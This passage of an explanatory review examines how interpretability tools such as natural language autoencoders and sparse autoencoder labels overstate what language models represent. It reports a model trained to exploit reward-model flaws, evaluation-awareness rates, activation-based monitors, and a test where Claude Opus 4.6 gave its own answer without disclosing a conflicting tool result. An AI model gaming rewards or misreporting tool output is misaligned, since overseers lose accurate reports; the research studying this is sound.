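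Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer on invented people, using a larger set with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 24 percent across the six attributes when the target had learned the same material, and 27 percent when the target had learned none of it. Patchscopes averaged 35 and 37 percent. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the second case, because the target had never been trained on the invented answers. The right answers must have come from the verbalizer, even if some were lucky guesses.

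The failures are harder to interpret. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only 25 percent, so the activations may not have contained the invented details in an easily readable form. It could therefore be understandable for a verbalizer to miss information in the target, but this doesn't justify adding facts that the target lacked.

These tests used models with about eight billion parameters and didn't include NLAs, but the same question arises for NLAs because the verbalizer starts with everything the target has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores its answers during training. Part of its training data described a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. AI agents that used the NLA could work out why the model behaved as it did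 without searching its training data, which agents with an SAE could not reliably do. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

The text used to train this NLA didn't mention the study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so information about the study could have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation. The activation probably contributed something, since NLAs trained on a later layer didn't produce terms related to reward models. The source may not matter much to someone investigating how the model was trained, because the study was in the model's training data either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it gave a particular answer.

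### Current use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use NLAs to come up with hypotheses they can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Those examples are much stronger evidence than the descriptions, but without the descriptions the researchers might not have known to look for them.

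An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced that anyone can use Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B for free on Neuronpedia. They warned users about confabulation and invited researchers to develop better tests. They also gave the verbalizer single SAE features and sometimes got reasonable labels, but they called the experiment "super unscientific" and didn't know why it worked. A non-expert can now get several paragraphs about any word in a conversation. Some may have found the tool through Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which has a section on "what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

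Anthropic is also giving more priority to methods that inspect activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

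## How a fluent description overstates what the model represents

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about the hopeful names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage and adds that such names can mislead the public and influence how experts think about their own systems.

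SAE features start with names like G0034 because the software only numbers them. Unlike McDermott's programmers, people who label features usually look at some evidence first, but they can still claim more than the evidence supports. This happens in four common ways.

| Overstatement | Description | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| The label is broader than the feature | "Responds to years" | It responds to some years |
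| One label stands for several meanings | "Responds to songs" | It responds to songs in one collection of text and to something else in another |
| A correlation becomes a cause | "The model uses this to work out dates" | It is active when dates appear |
| A state becomes a belief or intention | "The model believes this is a test" | The activation differs between tests and ordinary use |

### Labels that are too broad

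About 1,700 of the neuron labels from OpenAI's project on GPT-2 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these top-scoring labels. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. If the label was right, all of these words and phrases should have activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

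On average, a neuron activated on only 64 percent of the words that fit its label, and the label covered only 50 percent of the words that activated the neuron. Many labels were therefore both too broad and too narrow. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also activated on part of a sentence about revamping a website.

The labels did contain real information. They averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels assigned to neurons at random scored zero. But OpenAI's score did not help identify the better labels, since its correlation with the new measure was −0.1. One reason may be that all 300 labels had high OpenAI scores, which left little room for a correlation.

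As with the invented husky feature, a test on random snippets can give a perfect score to a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues calculate how easily this happens with OpenAI's method, which tested a label on five text snippets that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one snippet in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that the test exposes the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

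Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean only pizza toppings or all Italian food, so a reader can make the label fit almost any new example. Readers also can't ask what was meant, as they could in conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language. That would be more precise, but most non-experts couldn't read it.

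### One label for several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which texts researchers use. The researchers took neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each one.

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket. Any one of these collections would have supported a neat label that was wrong for the other two.

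Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They also had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 82% |
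| At random | 14% |

The result for random directions is more worrying because a researcher could pick a meaningless direction, look at its strongest examples and find a convincing theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in latent space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of text also tends to occupy its own region, so the neighbours differ from one collection to another.

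A label can be right about novels without being right about text in general, though some directions did keep their meaning between collections. The researchers measured whether a word became steadily more or less common as they moved along a neuron's direction. This was true of 27 percent of the pairs of neurons and words in the novels and 23 percent in one of the Wikipedia collections. In only about 6 percent of pairs did the word's frequency rise in both collections or fall in both.

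The researchers' main advice was to test labels on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using a dataset that combines many kinds of text. It also studies only neurons that promote one particular next word, which are probably less likely to have several meanings. The examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two kinds of text, although, according to the paper, the illusion could return for a neuron that responds strongly to only one kind.

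Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious response because they are meant to give each meaning its own feature, but they only reduce the problem. One feature described earlier responds to cats but promotes words such as "cute", so no single phrase covers both. Labels also still depend on the choice of text. A label based on web pages may not hold for hospital notes, and a doctor reading it would have no way to know.

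### Correlations worded as causes

If someone calls a neuron "the year neuron", most readers will assume the model uses it to handle years. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of claim by moving values between prompts. For example, they could give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

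The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had this effect, so their main tests changed groups of neurons. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, and included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they chose neurons at random, by their labels, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

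On most tasks, the GPT-2 neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as those chosen at random, so the labels were usually no better than guessing for deciding which part of the model to edit. Number neurons did better than random ones but much worse than those chosen by correlation.

Correlations can still help find causes. The neurons that most closely followed the relevant words had large effects, and in the first layer the top 20 percent accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. Part of the problem was that the labels described the correlations poorly. A single neuron may also be too small a unit, since even the smaller groups that had clear effects contained hundreds of neurons.

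Later researchers changed both the unit they studied and the test they used. They now often switch off or amplify an SAE feature and label its effect on the output separately.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

An accurate label can also credit the model with something it never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using Pythia, a family of language models that researchers often use for experiments. They tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the settings that training adjusts, and compared five versions.

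| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | They replaced every parameter with random numbers of a similar size |
| Partly randomised | They did the same but kept the learned numbers that represent each token at the input and output |
| Untrained | They used the model as it was before its first training step |
| Control | They gave the trained model new random numbers for a token every time it appeared |

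They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, usually with 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature and then scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing, where it uses the label to judge whether the right tokens are marked.

In many settings, labels for the randomised networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one. With the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. With small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, the randomised versions scored relatively low, so the test was better at separating trained from randomised versions.

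Features of a random network can have good labels because the network responds to the same word fairly consistently. The word always enters as the same list of numbers. If "Monday" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, an SAE can find a direction for it and a language model can correctly label the feature "Monday". The control breaks this link, since "Monday" enters as different numbers each time. Heap and colleagues also used small artificial networks to show that random layers can preserve structure already in the input, and might strengthen it. They left open which of these explains the results for Pythia.

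The features of trained and randomised networks were not alike in every way. To measure how closely a feature was tied to particular tokens, the researchers calculated its entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*, across its strongest examples. Using logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 for a feature that activates only on "Monday" and about 2.8 for one that activates equally on all seven days of the week. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features there depended less on single words. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low, and most features responded to only one token or a few.

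Heap and colleagues found that features from trained models were more complex and abstract than those from random networks, especially in later layers, but the average score did not reflect this. They are clear that their results do not show that trained models' features are meaningless. The label "responds to the word 'Monday'" could be true of a feature in either a trained or a random network. Saying that the model has learned the concept of Monday is a stronger claim, and a high fuzzing score isn't enough to support it.

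Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. In one, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values, either its directions or the pattern of which features activate. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, against 0.72, on a test of whether features reveal known properties of the text, and 0.73, against 0.72, on a test that edited the model's behaviour. So even some tests that involve changing the model can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features.

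*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for images by comparing their features with concepts that people have marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. One of its scores fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE or random activations. A score can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from these baselines, at least where someone has already marked the concepts that matter.

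### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that results like these are part of a wider problem with how researchers test explanations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the photographs.

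The mistake was running many tests without correcting for their number. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 apparent discoveries. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomised version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this with some success.

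A standard correction removes the false correlations, but it wouldn't remove the random-network result for Pythia. Those labels did predict activations better than chance, though not much better than labels for a network that had learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and reporting how much higher the trained network scores. This need not take much computation, since with 20 randomised versions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

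The paper also warns against measuring one thing and claiming another. For example, a researcher might show that a classifier can read a concept from a model's activations, then report that the model computes the concept. More data would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't show that the model computes the concept.

Comparison with a random network is only a first step. Large networks often have several routes to the same output, so incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits, or at least say that they haven't ruled out the others. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate ideas. The exemption seems reasonable for a label that a researcher will test further, but not for one that a hospital or court will treat as a finding.

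### States worded as beliefs or intentions

The most serious overstatements concern what a model thinks or wants. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus had instructions to report the tool's results accurately, but it answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. The researchers then used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe Opus's activations.

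The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had probably registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of the model's features suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mostly on that answer. Someone who saw only the word "deception" could easily have concluded that Opus intended to deceive.

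Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the way researchers train NLAs makes such claims unreliable. A description can identify an activation by saying enough to pick it out from others, and it can characterise the activation by saying what it does in the model. In their example, "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" identifies a state, and "the model deciding to soften bad news" characterises it.

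During training, the verbalizer receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8).

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 |
| The same, plus "the model is deciding to soften bad news" | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.01 |
| The same, plus "the model is estimating the reader's social class" | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.01 |

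Both additions halve the error and earn the same reward, even if the one about social class is false, because the reward depends only on how the words change the rebuilt activation.

An experiment on the model can distinguish between these claims. Šekrst and Geld describe earlier research on how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the replacement should have made no difference, so the experiment could have proved the explanation wrong, which an accurate reconstruction could not do.

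The verbalizer has been compared to people who explain their own choices. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had a record of the original choice. There is often no such record for checking a verbalizer's description of an activation. Nobody can look up whether Opus believed it was being tested, or whether a model has a hidden goal that nobody deliberately gave it.

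### Can editing a description answer the objection?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a good reply, because they didn't rely on reconstruction alone. As described earlier, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions changed what Opus wrote. The rhyming result was clearer with Claude Haiku 3.5, where they replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description and the rhyme consistently changed to "mouse". They used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

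Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue that they don't validate the reconstruction score. The edited word sends the reconstructor to a different region of latent space, and researchers learn what that region does only by steering the model and watching its output. This seems right, because the evidence comes from the experiment, and a false description of the same region could have had the same reconstruction score. They also argue that the "penalty" result leaves open whether the activation holds a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

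The reply still matters in practice because an NLA makes it easy to turn a sentence into an experiment. Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about what an activation does by editing them. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score doesn't support the claim. If the activation does change, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and check whether its behaviour fits the claim. Until researchers have done this, Šekrst and Geld would list the claim separately as a hypothesis.

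Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so a second reply is that the reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth. But Šekrst and Geld point out that, in the same results, deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the activation, and that true claims just tend to be closest.

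That argument is less decisive than the paper suggests, because a rough measure of accuracy would also give some credit to a claim that was nearly right. The paper's better evidence is that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although a reward for truth should have reduced it. The deletion test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

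Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to claims about what an activation does. They admit elsewhere that such claims can change the score, so it would be more accurate to say that the score doesn't show whether the claims are true.

### The paper and the announcement

Anthropic published its technical paper on NLAs and its public announcement on the same day in May 2026. The announcement, titled "Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text", describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". It contrasts older tools, which only trained researchers can interpret, with NLAs, which it introduces as a method that "does speak for itself—literally". It also explains that Anthropic considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, the standard that Šekrst and Geld reject.

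The biggest difference concerns whether Claude knows it is being tested. According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of this on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. It gives figures of 16 percent for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations. The announcement omits a warning from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that such rates don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

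The warning matters because a single reference to a test among the 50 sampled descriptions was enough for a response to count as "aware". If each description had a 0.5 percent chance of containing such a reference by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of responses counted would be:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The low figures for ordinary use suggest that mistakes are rarer than this on ordinary text, but mistakes could still be more common on text that looks like a benchmark. One phrase that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which may reflect only how the problem looks. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97 percent of the time, but this shows only that the grader applied their definition consistently.

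The announcement does warn that descriptions can be wrong, and gives an example of an invented quotation. It also says that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, and that Anthropic looks for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. But most of these caveats come near the end, after the reader has already read that NLAs "revealed" what Claude was thinking.

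The technical paper is more careful, but it uses some of the same language. Its abstract refers to "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and the section on rewards describes a "latent belief". Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for news reports that NLAs reveal AI models' thoughts, but someone who read only the abstract could reach a similar conclusion. It would be more defensible to say that, for 26 percent of SWE-bench problems, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test.

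## Whether descriptions help people predict the model

An accurate description of a feature may not help people predict what the model will do. For example, a radiologist could learn that a feature "responds to irregular tumour margins" and still be no better at telling which scans the model will flag. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which a person reads an explanation and then predicts what the model will do on new inputs.

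*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that people understand a model's rules only if they can use those rules to predict its output. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a weaker test. They may like it because it matches what they would have looked for themselves, and still predict the output wrongly.

### Setting up a fair test

People can often guess what a model will do without help, so a test needs a comparison group. In a pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 42 people predicted which of two images a unit in a network would respond to more strongly. The comparison group was right 83 percent of the time, which left little room for an explanation to help.

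Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared each person's predictions of a model's output before and after seeing explanations. Participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted again. They also took a counterfactual test, in which they saw the model's prediction for one input and predicted its output for an altered version.

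A second attempt might be better just because of practice, so Colin and colleagues gave different people different conditions. They also hid the explanations during the test, since an explanation can give away the answer. This probably happened in the ProtoPNet study described earlier, where people could tally the scores on the screen. Their measure of usefulness is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

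A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

### When an explanation is worse than none

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations were wordless heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's decision. In each of three rounds, workers studied five images with the model's predictions and then predicted its answer for seven new images. The table gives the average utility for a control and two of the six methods tested.

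| What workers saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps from Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Heat maps from SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Heat maps unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and heat maps made this easy to notice. In the last round, workers who had learned with Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted 84.1 percent of its answers, compared with 62.9 percent for those who had seen no heat maps.

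The researchers calculated the unrelated heat maps from the image alone, without using the model. Workers who learned with these maps did slightly worse than those without heat maps on two of the three tasks, and the researchers concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This is plausible, but the drops were only about 5 percent, workers did slightly better on the leaf task, and the paper doesn't report that either drop was statistically significant.

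None of the six methods helped people predict the model's output on the foxes. The researchers think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not which features it detects there. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the model is responding to the ears' shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would help people.

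Heat maps show where in an image a model responds but not what it responds to, which Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, gives as a reason for moving to explanations based on concepts. Words seem well suited to supplying the missing information, since "pointed ears" specifies a shape that a coloured patch can't.

### Turning example curves into rules

*LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding words to prototypes helps people predict a classifier's output. The data were time series, which are measurements taken one after another, such as a heart recording. Most people can see that two curves differ but find it hard to say how.

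The researchers first trained a classifier called MiniRocket and recorded its predictions. For each class it predicted, they chose three typical curves from the training data with a method called k-medoids. The method looks for the curves *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ that make this total as small as possible:

Σ min(*d*(*x*ᵢ, *m*₁), *d*(*x*ᵢ, *m*₂), *d*(*x*ᵢ, *m*₃)), summed over all curves *x*ᵢ in the class

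Every curve should therefore be close to at least one of the three. The distance *d* is dynamic time warping, which stretches or shrinks parts of the curves in time before comparing them. If two curves have the same peak but one reaches it slightly later, subtracting them point by point gives a large difference, while dynamic time warping gives a small one. The prototypes are real curves, not averages, so people can look at them.

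GPT-5.1 then received pictures of the prototypes and wrote a few short rules for each class. For the Chinatown dataset, the rules described the start of the curve. In one class, the early values are clearly above zero and then drop steeply, while in the other they stay close to zero and hardly vary. For ECG200, a set of heart recordings, the rules covered several parts of the curve. One class recovers slowly after an early valley and often has a bump near the end, while the other recovers quickly and then tends to drift downwards.

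The 20 participants were graduate students in computer science or people with similar technical training. Each worked on both datasets, seeing prototypes alone for one and prototypes plus rules for the other. Half started with Chinatown and half with ECG200. For each dataset, they predicted how the classifier would label ten new curves and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Agreement with the classifier, prototypes only | Agreement, prototypes and rules |
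|---|---|---|
| Chinatown (easy) | 0.798 | 0.930 |
| ECG200 (hard) | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.784 | 0.861 |

On Chinatown, the rules led to about 13 more correct predictions per 100 curves. On ECG200, they led to about two more, which could easily be chance with ten people in each condition. Yet confidence rose more on ECG200, from 2.68 to 4.13. On Chinatown it rose from about 3.1 to 3.75, based on the overall averages.

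Thirteen participants did better with rules, three did worse and four did the same (p = 0.017). Each person's two scores come from different datasets, so the comparison depends on the groups being balanced. The researchers also generated three sets of rules for each dataset and used the one that worked best for a language model. A hospital that generated only one set might get worse rules, particularly for data like ECG200, where repeated attempts produced quite different rules.

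People more used to reading time-series plots predicted the classifier better (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity with machine learning made almost no difference (0.09). If this holds beyond the 20 people studied, a nurse who reads heart traces every day might predict it better than a programmer who doesn't.

### Vague rules and precise rules

In interviews, most participants said that the rules helped them focus on the right part of the plot. Their main complaint was that the rules were vague. Words such as "often", "sharp" and "tends to" are easy to read, but two people can apply them differently to a curve near the boundary between classes. For example, the ECG200 rules distinguish slow from fast recovery without giving a cut-off, and the other rules may not help classify a heart trace that recovers at a moderate speed.

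A precise rule, such as the invented example "the average of points 20 to 35 is below 0.4", would avoid this problem because it gives everyone the same answer. But such a rule is hard to apply by eye and harder to remember, and it gives little sense of the curve's shape. The Chinatown rules were a compromise that described one region with approximate values, such as 0.1 for the average at the start. This was possible because the classes differed mainly in one place.

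Martí-Pérez and colleagues suggest keeping the everyday wording but linking each vague phrase to a specific part of the plot. For ECG200, this might mean marking where "recovery" begins and ends, perhaps beside two examples that fall just on either side of the cutoff for "fast". They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't help if the classifier relied on a combination of small differences that no short rule could describe.

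### Why a language model can't stand in for the reader

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to make the predictions instead. Before recruiting anyone, Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on four datasets. They also list results from an earlier study in which people saw only prototypes.

| Who made the predictions, and from what | Chinatown | UMD | ECG200 | Sony |
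|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, from prototypes | 70% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, from rules | 97% | 92% | 67% | 57% |
| People in the earlier study, from prototypes | 66% | 96% | 72% | 72% |

On UMD, the rules raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from near chance to 92 percent, mostly by making up for its weakness at comparing the pictures. People had already reached 96 percent without any rules, so GPT-5.1's scores alone would have greatly overstated how much the rules could help people. GPT-5.1 also wrote the rules it applied, so it may have followed their wording better than a person would.

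The language model correctly indicated that rules would help on Chinatown and do little on ECG200. This makes it useful for discarding bad rules early, as the researchers recommend.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a larger gap between people and language models. In the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first knowing only its answer to the original question and then also seeing GPT-4's written explanation of that answer. The explanations did not describe GPT-4's activations, but the test works the same way.

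With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two language models used as judges gained more accuracy, about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and about 30 for the weaker one. The judges' averages also cover explanations from two other models, so the comparison isn't exact. But even on the same questions, a judge and a volunteer made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

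The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations helped so little. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, one volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

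### Predicting when a feature activates

Doctors made the predictions in *Explanations that Transfer*, a 2026 study by Bouchacourt and Brison at the health technology company Doctolib. The system being explained searches medical literature for passages that answer a question. It turns each question and passage into a list of numbers and looks for close matches. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these lists. A small medical language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages and questions that activated it most. One feature, for example, got the label "bone" and a sentence about bone tissue and bone regeneration.

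Five medical experts each received 30 feature descriptions, each paired with a passage, and rated whether the passage would activate the feature, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half of the passages activated the feature. The researchers averaged the five ratings for each pair and counted 27 of the 30 predictions as correct. All three errors were missed activations.

This is one of the most encouraging results for text labels, because the readers were experts in the subject, not in AI, and a coin flip would have got about 15 right. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, out of thousands. The experts' averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. When a language model predicted activations for a much broader set of features, the correlation was only 0.44 on the collection used for training, and between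 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. Some of the difference may be because the experts were better judges, but much of it must come from the choice of features.

Averaging also hides how well a single doctor would do, because five people's mistakes partly cancel out. Bouchacourt and Brison don't mention using near misses, so the experts could have scored well even with labels that were too broad, like the invented "dogs" label.

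Predicting a feature is also easier than predicting the system. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks what laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and one containing the answer twenty-third. The features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" all favoured the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. The labels make the mistake easy to understand afterwards, but to predict it, a doctor would have had to know how strongly each feature would respond and how the system would add them up, which the experiment did not test.

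In another study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the labels themselves. The study recruited 21 people and analysed the answers of 16. Participants looked at images that activated two features of an image model, described what each feature responded to, and then predicted how strongly it would respond to different parts of new images. Most people recognised "branches" and "water", much the same labels that the language model Gemma produced.

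Yet their predictions were only moderately accurate, with an average correlation of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and accuracy varied widely between people. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, even though it worked from written captions instead of the images. People who agreed on the word "water" could still disagree about whether, and how strongly, a wet rock or a distant lake should count. Six of the test images didn't activate the feature, and fewer than half of the participants recognised all or nearly all of them. The participants who did had generally written more detailed descriptions.

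Chiaburu and colleagues interpret their results as support for using language models to score labels, since people and Gemma tended to do well on the same images (a correlation of 0.62). The comparison used only 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The study also covered only two features, too few to tell us much about the thousands that an SAE produces.

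### Concepts and image classifiers

Some studies measure whether concept explanations help people do a task better, without asking them to predict the model. In *CoProNN*, for example, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked people to identify wild bees. An entomologist had suggested phrases that distinguish five species, such as "fuzzy orange", and an image generator turned each phrase into a set of prototype pictures. The method compares a photograph's activation with those of the prototypes to find which concepts are present. The resulting explanation might be that a bee belongs to a certain species because it is fuzzy and orange.

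Everyone saw the classifier's suggested species for ten photographs, and one group also saw the concepts. The 34 people with concepts identified an average of 8.24 bees correctly, compared with 8.05 for the 41 people without. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.19, since scores varied by more than one correct answer from person to person, though the researchers describe it as an improvement. The group with concepts also accepted fewer of the classifier's wrong suggestions (23.5 percent against 29.3 percent), but that difference is too small to mean much either.

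In *CoProNN*, about 62 percent of the 34 participants surveyed agreed that the explanations helped them understand causality. The study didn't test whether they could predict which species the classifier would choose, so it provides no direct evidence that they understood the classifier.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied concept bottleneck models, which must decide which concepts are present before choosing an answer. Engineers choose the concepts in advance, so the name of each one is known. In one experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. When the model was accurate, players who saw its concepts, such as the total value of their hand, made the best move 91.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for players who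 saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 percent.

These gains don't clearly show that people understood the model. The accurate model was right about 99 percent of the time, so people could improve just by following it more often, and those who saw concepts did agree with it more.

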